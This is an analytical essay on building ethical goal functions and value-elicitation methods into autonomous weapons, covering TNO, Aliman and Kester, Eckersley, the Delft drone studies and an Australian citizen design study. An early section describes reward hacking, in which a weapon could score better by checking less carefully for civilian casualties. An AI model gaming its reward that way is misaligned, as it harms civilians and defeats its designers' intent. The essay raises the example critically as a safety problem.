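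Next, rocket artillery gathers in a nearby village. If the function doesn't cover a new threat like this, the operator is supposed to take over again. But she handed over control because she could no longer see what was happening, and she still can't.

TNO has since given the goal function a smaller role. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024) list it as one of 15 methods, alongside training soldiers and fencing off the machine's workplace. They use a car to illustrate how a goal function is used. They also warn that the people who must supply the values may lack the time to take part and often find their values hard to put into words.

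### Scoring more than the outcome

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that many old objections to utilitarianism reappear as safety problems in AI systems that maximise a reward. One is reward hacking, where a system exploits omissions in its reward formula to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For instance, a weapon that loses points for every civilian casualty it detects could improve its score by checking less carefully for casualties.

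To deal with failures of this kind, Aliman and Kester (2019) developed the theory behind TNO's function in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Kester also co-wrote the *Militaire Spectator* article.) Their first example is a system told to make all people happy, which might kill everyone, because when nobody is left, no one is unhappy. A better definition of happiness does not solve the problem, because a system told to make everyone flourish could secretly kill people until the few who remained, unaware of the killing, all flourished.

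The final state in that last case is good by the system's measure, but people are horrified by how the system got there. A function that scores only final states cannot account for that horror. Aliman and Kester call this mistake the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment, in which people write the function as if they were detached observers but then judge its results as people with feelings.

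The proposed remedy is to score the whole event. A classical utilitarian function has the form *U*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the state of the world after an action. The augmented version is *U*ₓ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the state beforehand, *a* is the action and *x* is the person judging. The same final state can therefore receive different scores depending on how it came about and who is judging it.

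The extra terms come partly from moral philosophy. Virtue ethics concentrates on the agent, duty-based ethics on the act and utilitarianism on the outcome, and Aliman and Kester wanted a function that could include all three. They also draw on the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, whose theory of dyadic morality holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. In *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022), they settle on four elements: the agent, the action, the person affected and the perceiver, who judges the act. They cite a finding that people consider a crash more severe when the car was driving itself, whatever the cause. The perceiver's culture, past experience and state of health can also affect the judgement.

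Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative because it describes what a society would want a machine to do, given goals the society has chosen, and does not prescribe what is right. They compare it to a scaffold that its users fill in. "Non-normative" is a fair description of the empty scaffold, but once a government fills it in and loads it into a weapon, descriptive claims about what society wants determine whom the weapon kills. The step from those claims to a claim about what the weapon ought to do still needs a defence.

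### Two ways to stop a drone

The extra terms can reverse a decision, as an invented example shows. An explosive drone is flying towards a naval dockyard. The automatic defences can shoot it down over the quay, where the debris is expected to kill two dock workers, or send a false signal that diverts it to a fishing boat, killing the one man aboard. If only deaths count, shooting scores −2 and diverting scores −1, so the system diverts the drone.

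Now suppose that the function also scores the agent, the act and the person affected:

| Element | Shoot down | Divert |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: expected deaths | −2 | −1 |
| Agent: fails in its role as a protector | 0 | −1 |
| Act: uses a bystander as a shield | 0 | −3 |
| Person affected: had no warning | 0 | −1 |

Two observers weigh these elements differently. A town resident gives 70% of the weight to the outcome and 10% to each of the others. A fisherman gives 40% to the outcome and 20% to each of the others. Their scores are:

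| Observer | Shoot down | Divert |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Fisherman | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Total | −2.2 | −2.6 |

The system now shoots the drone down, although the resident would still prefer to divert it. The result depends on who takes part. With more than three residents for every fisherman, the system goes back to diverting the drone, even though the people most likely to die from that policy oppose it.

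The fuller function is a weighted sum, so a duty can still be outweighed. If the debris would kill four dock workers instead of two, even the fisherman's score is higher for using another fisherman as a shield. The laws of war forbid using civilians to shield military targets, however many lives it saves. To allow for this, Elands and colleagues suggest that designers might hard-code some rules as "red lines", at some loss of utility. The weapon would then work much like Arkin's governor, which checks its prohibitions before it calculates anything.

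### Turning judgements into weights

The scores and weights in the example are made up, and in a real function they would have to come from people. Aliman and Kester doubt that asking people is enough, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel about future events. They suggest letting people experience a possible event in virtual or augmented reality before they judge it.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, describe how researchers might check a goal function before it is deployed. Participants would watch a film, listen to an immersive audio story or enter a virtual scene showing the situation, the action and its result. Researchers would record how pleasant or unpleasant each person felt from moment to moment, add up each person's scores over the simulation, and then combine the totals for all participants.

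This measure would be a poor guide for weapons. Because it adds up feelings over time, a ten-minute film of a strike would count for about twice as much as a five-minute film of it. The measure could also rate a justified strike as worse than an unjustified one, because the justified strike may be terrible to watch while the other appears only as smoke in the distance.

The method of combining judgements is simpler. Society first agrees on a list of measurable factors that may count, on a way of adding up the results and on a test of whether the function is working, such as public satisfaction with the system. Each person then divides a fixed total weight among the factors:

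*U*ₓ = *w*₁*f*₁(*C*₁) + *w*₂*f*₂(*C*₂) + … , with *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … = 1

Here each *C* is a group of related factors, and each *f* describes how the person's concern grows as the factor increases. For example, a tenth death might matter as much as the first, or less, or more. Society's function is the sum of everyone's personal functions. Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting and want it repeated at regular intervals, as elections are. Experts, for example from the legislature, could stand in for the public by estimating the result of a full vote.

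Under this scheme, people have to agree only on the list and the procedure, not on their values. But the voters belong to the society that owns the weapon, and many of the people at risk from it live elsewhere. Heijnen and colleagues name citizens in a mission area as a group to involve, but give no method for involving them.

### The 2025 study of automated vehicles

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) were the first to build an ethical goal function from people's choices, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and kept the answers of 87. Of the participants, 78% were students and 80% were aged 18 to 24. The study concerned cars, not weapons, and none of its scenarios involved an enemy or an order to attack.

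Each participant read 24 scenarios in which an automated vehicle faced an unavoidable dilemma, and in each one chose between two actions or declined both. The actions differed in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the vehicle's action and environmental harm. The researchers never put serious and light physical harm in the same question, because they expected that participants would avoid the serious harm and ignore everything else.

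The resulting function works in two stages. If one option involves death or severe injury and the other involves at most a minor injury, the vehicle picks the less harmful one. Otherwise it adds up weights for all six respects and picks the higher total. The researchers estimated the weights with a multinomial logit model, a standard statistical method that finds the weights under which the participants' actual choices are most likely. When two options have totals *U*ᴬ and *U*ᴮ and nobody declines both, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability

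*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*U*ᴬ − *U*ᴮ))

For serious cases, a death had a weight of −0.70 and a severe injury +0.45. With everything else equal, the predicted share of people choosing the injury over the death is about 76%. Severe psychological trauma had a weight of −1.54. Harming someone with no responsibility for the danger had a weight of −1.89, compared with zero for harming someone fully responsible.

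Some weights have strange consequences. A minor traffic offence, such as briefly crossing into a bus lane, had a weight of −1.71. Suppose the vehicle can either obey the law and kill someone, or cross into the bus lane and severely injure the same person. The first option scores −0.70 and the second scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the vehicle obeys the law and kills the person. The first stage does not prevent this because it puts death and severe injury in the same group. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, while only 13% said the same about legality.

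The bus lane result probably reflects a problem with the estimates more than the participants' morals. The model gave a minor offence a worse weight than a moderate one, and 13 pairs of its estimates for serious cases were so closely correlated that the data could hardly separate them. After Gros and colleagues dropped or merged some of the terms, the simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. That is evidence of a pattern in the choices, but a weapon that followed this function would often act against the participants' judgement.

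The participants also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues interpret this as genuine moral disagreement, since the participants passed checks for attention and consistency. If so, the average weights may reflect the views of almost none of the participants. Only 19% of them thought the six respects fully covered the decision.

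Later work has continued to focus on cars. In a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) places the ethical goal function in a feedback loop that would revise it as evidence and values change.

### Conditions that no ranking can satisfy

Better surveys would not remove every difficulty. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that no complete ranking of outcomes can respect certain moral commitments all at once. He included autonomous weapons among the systems affected, because they may have to trade the lives of soldiers, civilians and people who have surrendered against one another.

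His argument uses results from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Quality:** at least one population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding extra people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
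- **Inequality aversion:** if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even at a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.

The conditions conflict, although each sounds reasonable. Suppose the excellent population in the quality condition is 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. By dominance addition, raising them to 101 and adding a huge number of people at 1 gives a population that is at least as good. If enough people are added, inequality aversion implies that a population of the same size with everyone at 2 is at least as good again. Raising everyone to 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance, so the last population is better than the first. But a life at 3 is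 barely worth living, so the quality condition makes the first population at least as good as the last. No utility function can satisfy all these conditions, because it would have to give the last population a higher number than the first and also a number no higher than the first.

Eckersley argues that learning the function from people's choices does not help, because people who hold all four commitments will make choices that form the same cycle. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build the rejection of one commitment into the function while people disagree so much about which to give up.

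He proposes giving the system uncertain objectives. In one version, the system can judge that two outcomes are not equal but that neither is better. At least two of the comparisons in the circle must then stay undecided, since settling all but one would settle the last. In the other version, the system assigns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better. Since the four conditions cannot all hold, their probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 100%, so at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* conditions, at least one probability must be 1/*n* or more.

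A system with uncertain objectives also needs a way to proceed when they don't clearly favour one action. Options Eckersley suggests include doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and asking a person. One of his rules is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise to ask a person.

The theorem applies to few of the decisions a weapon makes. A gun that defends a ship doesn't choose between a small happy population and a vast miserable one. Eckersley also conjectures that similar conflicts arise between almost any competing goals, such as freedom, fairness and welfare. This conjecture matters more for weapons than the theorem does, and it is plausible because there is no agreed way to weigh an enemy conscript's life against a civilian's.

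### How far updating the function answers Eckersley

Aliman and Kester reply that the theorems apply only to functions that rank outcomes in isolation. Their function ranks events as particular people see them. Most people today would reject a move to a vast population with lives barely worth living. People who already lived in such a population might reject a move to a small, happy one, because most of them would have to die out or be killed. Both reactions make sense, and a function that accounts for the starting point and the observer can represent them.

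This is a good answer to the charge that the ranking must be the same for everyone at all times, but it helps less at the moment the weapon makes a decision. At that moment there is one starting point and one set of weights, and the function still gives each option a single number. If the options differ in the ways that the four conditions describe, the numbers must break at least one condition. Updating the function later may change which condition it breaks. An update cannot undo a strike made under the old weights, but it can correct weights that turn out badly, and it lets a society change its mind without rebuilding the weapon.

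Aliman and Kester also object to Eckersley's remedy. They argue that giving a machine a set of probabilities and letting it resolve the uncertainty amounts to letting it throw dice over a matter of life and death, and makes accountability harder to trace. They also say that people may think of an option nobody had listed, whereas present-day AI cannot. They accept uncertain objectives if the system must refer the decision to a person whenever it is uncertain which option to choose, which is also one of Eckersley's suggestions.

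The two sides are therefore closer in practice than in theory, but asking a person takes time and a working radio link. TNO wants to use ethical goal functions without a human in the loop against attacks that are too fast to consult anyone. The designers must then decide beforehand what the weapon does when its goal function does not clearly favour one action. Holding fire is the obvious default, but on a ship under missile attack it could result in the deaths of everyone aboard.

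## The Dutch studies: experiments with soldiers and civilians, and a panel of experts

Gros and colleagues built an ethical goal function from people's choices about cars. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, also in the Netherlands, have asked people about autonomous weapons, first in two experiments with 533 people in all and then in online discussions among 14 experts. Ilse Verdiesen led the work, with support from the Royal Netherlands Army. Her main collaborators were Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI, and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio. The team used value sensitive design and concentrated on its empirical part.

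The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, holds that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crosses "a fundamental moral line". Verdiesen found almost no research into which values define that line, or whether soldiers and civilians care about the same ones.

### Choosing what to measure

Verdiesen's master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), reports the first experiment. Before running it, she looked for relevant values in the literature, an online survey and interviews. The 57 people who completed the survey ranked non-maleficence first and autonomy last among the four values of medical ethics. Their top five from Cheng and Fleischmann's list of 16 values were security, intelligence, responsibility, justice and social order.

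Verdiesen then interviewed six experts: an AI researcher, three specialists in autonomous weapons (two of them campaigners) and two Dutch military officers. Each expert brought three photographs and explained what value each stood for. Verdiesen and a fellow student coded the interviews separately, compared their results and arrived at 22 values. These include human dignity, accountability, the ability to recall the weapon and a "right to be killed by a person".

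The experiment measured nine things: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. Only harm, human dignity and fairness appear by name in the combined list from the survey and the interviews, and none of the survey's top five was among the nine. Verdiesen acknowledges that the researchers made the final choice by rule of thumb, without an objective method. Several of the nine are not values in the ordinary sense. For example, support for a weapon is an attitude towards it, and an expectation is a prediction.

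Respondents rated one statement for each item, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The statement for dignity was "The actions of the drone respect human dignity." A low score therefore means that the respondent thought the drone did not respect dignity. It does not measure how much dignity matters to that person or how they would weigh it against the safety of a convoy, so a designer could not use these answers as weights in a utility function.

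### The attack near Mosul

Every respondent read about the same attack. An armed drone flies over a military convoy delivering supplies to a camp near Mosul in Iraq. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed from behind a mountain range. Four people are inside with large weapon-shaped objects, and the drone identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing all four, along with five children playing near the road.

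The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions. In one, a human operates the drone, and in another, the drone is autonomous. In the third, the drone is also autonomous, and the description adds that it considers several options on its own and "weighs the pros and cons" before it decides to attack. The outcome is the same in all three, so differences in the answers should reflect what people think about who or what made the decision.

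All three versions end with dead children because Verdiesen's pilot studies had shown the clearest effects when the attack killed bystanders. In the first pilot, with 510 people, support for the drone was much lower when bystanders died. Whether a human operated the drone made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. The result of the strike seems to have mattered more to those respondents than whether a human made the decision. The final experiments can't test this because they include no strike that spared the bystanders.

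The first sample came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Verdiesen e-mailed about 40 military colleagues, who passed the survey on to others. She kept 239 responses, 149 from military personnel and 90 from the ministry's civilian employees. Men gave 95% of the 239 responses. The survey was anonymous, so she could not check whether anyone had answered twice or forwarded the link to an outsider. The second sample was 294 civilians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Neither sample is representative of a country or an army.

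The defence sample also has a problem with its random assignment. Verdiesen had set the software to spread people evenly over the three versions, but 64 of the usable responses were for the human-operated drone and 96 for the autonomous drone without the extra sentence. Even if the software had assigned each person at random without balancing the groups, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 25. The software may have malfunctioned or, as Verdiesen suggests, some people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons may have quit when they were shown an ordinary drone. If people did quit for that reason, the groups may have differed in their attitudes before they read about Mosul.

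### Where soldiers and civilians agreed

*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports both experiments. The table gives average scores for four of the nine statements. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is for the drone that weighs pros and cons.

| Statement | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Civilians: human-operated | Civilians: autonomous |
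|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28, 24 | 29–31 | 29–31 |
| Its actions worry me | 53 | 67, 72 | 58 | 66, 70 |
| It can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30, 30 | 40–43 | 40–43 |
| It is to blame for the action | 23 | 15, 18 | 29 | 49, 50 |

Both samples worried more about the autonomous drone than the human-operated one, and anxiety was the only one of the four items on which their ratings differed in the same direction. The defence staff also trusted the autonomous drone less and thought it showed less respect for dignity. In the thesis, these differences are statistically significant. The civilians rated all the drones about equally on trust and dignity.

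Telling the defence staff that the drone weighed the pros and cons made no significant difference to their answers on dignity, anxiety or trust. That is a rough description of what an ethical goal function does, and it didn't reassure them. (It also didn't tell them which pros and cons the drone considered, or who had chosen them.)

Civilians blamed the autonomous drone much more than the human-operated one, while defence staff blamed it slightly less. Verdiesen and colleagues call the military result surprising. It is hard to interpret because respondents could only rate how much "the drone" was to blame. Soldiers who hold the commander responsible for launching an autonomous weapon would give the drone a low score, and so would soldiers who think nobody is to blame. The pilot studies asked about the commander separately, but the final version dropped those questions. Verdiesen also left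 blame out of the thesis's detailed analysis, so the small difference among defence staff may be due to chance.

In their 2019 article, Verdiesen and colleagues claim "common ground" between the two groups on dignity and anxiety. According to its summary, both groups saw less respect for dignity in autonomous weapons, but the civilians' scores don't support that. That leaves only anxiety as common ground, and Verdiesen and colleagues concede in the limitations discussion that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. They included it because they were curious how a future technology would compare with a current one.

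It is easy to mistake anxiety for a value because value sensitive design has no way of telling moral values from preferences, wishes and whims, as *Developing Tools to Counteract and Prevent Suicide Bomber Incidents*, a case study of the method, points out. Anxiety can still lead a researcher to a value, but only if someone asks what people are anxious about. Two respondents in the defence sample might have given the drone the same score for anxiety, yet their comments raised different concerns. One wanted a human to make the decision to attack until an algorithm could estimate collateral damage well, and a commander to have the final say on how to attack. The other thought that a drone could never decide to attack, because "war is a social interaction between human beings". Better software would partly meet the first concern but would not address the second.

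### A panel discusses a drone above a road

Verdiesen ended her thesis by proposing a much larger online experiment, but for her next study she chose a small group of experts who could talk to each other. Participants in a deliberation hear objections and reasons from people in other positions and can revise their views, whereas a survey records what people think before anyone has challenged them. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* recommends deliberative methods for this kind of design work and contrasts them with surveys that merely add up individual preferences. The political scientist James Fishkin lists five requirements for deliberation: accurate information, a fair comparison of positions, a diverse group, participants who weigh the arguments sincerely, and attention to the evidence for a view instead of to who holds it.

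Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, her doctoral thesis, describes the study, which she and Dignum first published in 2022. They used the Value Deliberation Process, which a Delft researcher named Pigmans developed and tried out at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam. It resembles the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer questions in rounds until they reach a consensus. Here the participants talk to each other directly, and the aim is for them to understand each other's views. Because of the pandemic, Verdiesen and Dignum ran it online:

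1. Before the session, each participant read a scenario with a set of options and wrote down one advantage and one disadvantage of each option.
2. The participants ranked the options from most to least acceptable.
3. At the session, they marked which values on a list of 16 were relevant to each option, and whether the option promoted or threatened them.
4. They discussed the values as a group.
5. They ranked the options again, and then discussed the rankings and the process.

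In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised bombs. An armed drone flies above to protect them, and it detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away. The participants ranked these options:

| Option | What the drone detects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and takes no further action |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack |
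| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically |
| D | Three people aiming weapons, whom facial recognition identifies with 99% confidence as members of an opposing group | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same as in D | Shares the identification with the commander and asks permission to attack |
| F | (None of the options is acceptable) | |

Only in C and D does the drone act as an autonomous weapon. In the others, a person makes the decision to fire.

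Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 took part, six in one session and eight in another. They could not use two participants' answers, because one had not filled in the first questionnaire in time and the other had completed the second ranking before the discussion. The remaining 12 were four researchers, three people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

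The group most often mentioned early warning, a quick response and the soldiers' safety as advantages. The disadvantages it listed included a late response, mistaken identifications, dehumanisation of the target and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The group first ranked the options A, B, E, C, D, F. After the discussion, C and D, the two autonomous options, swapped places, making the ranking A, B, E, D, C, F.

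From the list of 16 values, the participants marked eight as relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. They did not mark blame, trust, harm, human dignity or fairness, five items on the list that had also appeared in the 2019 experiments. Experts may still care about dignity, since the participants wrote down dehumanisation as one of the disadvantages. This suggests that people's answers depend a good deal on whether researchers ask them to give a rating, tick items on a list or write a sentence.

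At the end, the participants named values they found missing from the list, including distinction, precaution, necessity, accuracy, security, usability, human autonomy and the mental health of the troops. The list had included proportionality but not distinction or precaution, the other two main legal principles of targeting.

### Two readings of 99% confidence

Options C and D have the same ending, but D adds facial recognition and a confidence figure of 99%. Military participants without a background in computer vision thought the figure made the drone more reliable. A computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain, and that D was no improvement because it was harder to understand.

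Both readings make sense. A soldier may find D's 99% impressive compared with C, which gives no figure, or with what a tired sentry could make out at 300 metres. An expert in computer vision is more likely to consider how errors add up over many identifications. Even if the figure is accurate, about ten in every 1,000 identifications will be wrong. If it applies to each of the three people separately and the errors are independent, the chance that all three identifications are correct is 0.99³, or about 97%. The figure may also come from tests on clear photographs, in which case it may not hold for faces seen from above through dust.

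The disagreement matters for a specification because the two readings lead to different requirements. Someone who takes the figure at face value might write "attack only at 99% confidence or higher". The computer vision expert would probably want evidence of how often the system is right when it reports 99%, in conditions like those on the road. The discussion revealed the reason for the disagreement, which a designer could use. A survey that asked both people to rate the drone's reliability would have recorded only a high score and a low one.

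### How the counting rule can pick the winner

Verdiesen and Dignum combined the individual rankings into a group ranking using a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each individual ranking. A first place was worth one point, a second place two points and so on, and the option with the lowest total won.

In an invented example of how it works, five experts consider three options. Three think the drone should warn the soldiers or, failing that, ask permission to attack. The other two think a warning alone would leave the soldiers exposed.

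| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | Warn | Ask | Fire |
| Two experts | Ask | Fire | Warn |

The totals are:

- Warn: 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9
- Ask: 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8
- Fire: 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13

"Ask" wins the Borda count, but "warn" wins under majority rule because three of the five experts ranked it first. The Borda count favours an option that everyone finds acceptable, while majority rule favours the one that most people like best. A designer using the same ballots would therefore give a drone a different rule depending on the voting method.

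The Borda count also depends on which options are on the ballot, so whoever writes the list can affect the result, even by accident. Suppose the organisers had left out "fire", which none of the five put first. "Warn" would then have 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and "ask" would still have 8, so "warn" would win with the lower total.

This makes the one change in the expert study hard to interpret. When an expert who ranked C and D next to each other swaps them, the gap between their totals changes by two points. If C led by one point in the first round, one such swap was enough to put D ahead in the second.

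The rankings also don't show which options the experts accept, only which ones they prefer. An expert who put C fourth could consider it tolerable or a crime. Option F was supposed to capture such objections, but it came last in both rounds, and its place on a ballot doesn't show which other options that expert would reject. If the experts had marked every option they could accept, a designer would have learned more about whether to build C or D at all.

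### Did the discussion change anyone's values?

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. Some participants said they had deliberately changed the order of the options. Most said they had not, or had not meant to, but she infers that some of them changed it unconsciously.

The study could not establish this, because it had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion. People often answer moral questions differently the second time for no obvious reason. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers at Duke University and the games company Activision asked the same people ten times in two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. They warn that an AI system trained on unstable answers may not reflect the judgements of the people it learned from. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for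 Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that many participants gave the patients' characteristics quite different weights from one session to the next, and that a person's first few choices can be especially unstable. The experts were new to the task when they first ranked the options, so their rankings would probably have changed somewhat even without a discussion.

One participant said that the discussion had changed how she read the options. This may mean only that she had misunderstood an option and now understood it. Such a change is useful to a researcher who wants considered answers, but it is not evidence that her values had changed.

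The thesis also concludes that discussion changes people's perception of values. But the participants ranked options twice and marked the relevant values only once, before discussing them. A person can change their ranking after learning something about facial recognition while keeping the same values, or keep the same ranking even though their values have changed. To test the claim, the researchers would have had to ask about the values again after the discussion.

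Verdiesen defends the small sample by appealing to information power, the idea that a qualitative study needs fewer participants when each has more relevant information. Her aim was narrow, her participants knew the subject well, she used an established method, and they discussed a single case in depth. She adds that inviting laypeople would not have produced additional qualitative data. She also asked four outside experts to review the results, and the two who replied said they could use the results in their work.

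This is a fair defence of some of the findings. Twelve well-informed people are enough to show that a list of values has gaps, or that specialists can read the same figure in opposite ways, since one clear example establishes either point. The defence doesn't support the claim that discussion caused a change, or the group ranking, which might differ with 12 other experts. A different mix of professions could also change the ranking, since Verdiesen herself found that the participants' backgrounds influenced their rankings. Laypeople might well have contributed something new, such as how the scenario would look to people in the village down the road.

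The fixed options are a further limitation, because they exclude alternatives that would add detail to a specification. In Pigmans's process, the participants help to formulate the alternatives. Here Verdiesen wrote them from her own military and technical knowledge, discussed them with a second researcher and tested them in a pilot study. The experts could not propose that the soldiers take cover while the drone looks from another angle, or that it drop smoke in front of the rock. Nor could they choose a drone that asks permission and then attacks if it gets no reply within ten seconds. That option would address the worry about a late response but somewhat reduce human control.

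The preset list of values had a similar effect. Participants could name missing values only after both rankings. They never considered, option by option, whether the drone promoted or threatened distinction, although C and D differ mainly in how the drone identifies the people behind the rock.

Verdiesen writes that the participants gained more insight into each other's views. But she says a session like this will not achieve the method's main aim, which is to bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a mutual understanding of the arguments on both sides.

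### The Glass Box and the missing step

The eight values were supposed to become requirements through a method called the Glass Box. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Governance by Glass-Box* for AI systems whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to follow. People agree on limits for the system's inputs and outputs, then check that it stays within them without looking inside it.

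In the interpretation stage, people translate each value into norms and then into requirements, much as in a values hierarchy. They use rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a program that decides on mortgages. From the customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has might count as respecting privacy. The requirement is then that the program receives no other personal data.

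In the observation stage, people check the system against these requirements by formal proof, by simulation or by monitoring it in use. Monitoring requires norms that a machine can verify quickly and with few resources, and some norms can't be verified that way. A bank could train a mortgage program on its past decisions so that it treats similar customers alike. Checking that its decisions never differ from those in similar cases by more than a set percentage is much harder, because this requires data on many customers and a definition of "similar". Limits that are too crude will block a lot of acceptable behaviour, and limits that are too detailed will stop the system from adapting.

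Three of the experts' values show how this might work for the drone above the road. The rules are invented:

| Value | What counts as respecting it | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Staying inside the planned area | The drone's recorded positions |
| Human control | A commander's approval of each target | An approval in the log before every launch |
| Proportionality | An estimate of civilian deaths below the commander's limit | The estimate in the log |

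The first rule is easy to check, though it covers only a small part of what people mean by predictability. Checking the second can confirm that a commander pressed a button, but not that the commander had time to look at the picture. The third compares two numbers, so if the drone failed to detect a family behind the rock, the log will still show the attack as proportionate. The monitor may also detect a breach only after the missile has hit, so Verdiesen adds a review stage in which people examine the mission, hold someone to account for any breach and revise the norms before the next mission.

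Verdiesen and her colleagues have simulated part of this process for an unarmed surveillance drone, in what she calls a toy example. They left out weapons because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an armed drone. Three norms require the drone to stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area where an enemy could jam its electronics. Before the flight, the simulated planners check for a map and suitable weather, confirm that the planned route obeys the norms and ask for approval. After the flight, they compare the actual route with the norms and record any breach in a debriefing report. Nobody monitors the drone in the air, because the researchers assumed that it would have no working communications.

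All three norms in the simulation came from existing military procedures, not from the panel. The simulation was published in 2021, a year before the panel study. In her thesis, defended in April 2024, Verdiesen states that the project did not translate the experts' values into observable norms. She is convinced that this is possible in theory and in practice, but writes that how far it can go still needs research. The three norms are about where a drone may fly, which can be checked with GPS coordinates. Proportionality and accountability cannot be checked this way, so they would be a much harder test of the method.

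## The Australian study: citizens designing military systems on a budget

The Dutch project ended with eight values that nobody had yet turned into design requirements. An Australian team let members of the public choose the requirements directly. Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians each designed a mine-clearing submarine and a bomb-dropping drone on a limited budget. Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, who led the team, studies the ethics of technology at UNSW Canberra and has been a reserve soldier in the Dutch army since 2000. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) reports that human control was only one of many things participants wanted, and that they often spent their budget on other things.

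### Values with a price

The Dutch researcher Niek Mouter and his colleagues developed the method, called participatory value evaluation, for decisions about government spending. The usual tool for such decisions, cost-benefit analysis, values a public project by what people would pay for it out of their own income. A common objection, according to *Willingness to allocate public budget and Participatory Value Evaluation*, is that private choices may not fully reflect what people want as citizens. Participatory value evaluation therefore puts people in the position of the official who has to decide. They see the options, the effects of each and a limit such as a budget. They choose a set of options within the limit and explain their choices in writing. About 30,000 people in the Netherlands used it to advise their government on relaxing COVID-19 lockdowns.

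On a rating scale, a respondent can give top marks to safety, human control and accountability without giving anything up. This is one source of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they value in a survey and what they would choose if the choice had consequences. Boshuijzen-van Burken and her colleagues think earlier surveys about autonomous weapons, including the Dutch experiments, had this weakness. A designer who learns that the public considers everything important still doesn't know what to leave out. Under a spending limit, a respondent who wants better sensors has to give up something else.

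The budget limit removes only part of the bias, because the money is imaginary and no one will build the drone. The method is also more demanding than a rating scale. According to *Participatory value evaluation (PVE)*, a review of the method's potential for health policy, PVE may be more demanding for respondents and is less efficient than other methods, and researchers still need to establish how valid its results are.

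### Who decided what was for sale

The public could choose only from features that a much smaller group had drawn up. In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) report that they first interviewed seven people, including ethicists, engineers and former members of the military. The team asked them about threats to Australia because what people see as a threat reflects what they value. All seven were concerned about climate change.

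The team then invited 46 people to an anonymous online session, and 17 took part: five engineers, four lawyers, three ethicists and five others. Representatives of non-governmental organisations also contributed to the design work. Participants used the names of fruits and animals as pseudonyms, which made it harder for senior or talkative people to dominate. For two hours they moved notes around a shared digital whiteboard as they listed threats, proposed autonomous systems to counter them, named 51 values and matched values to systems.

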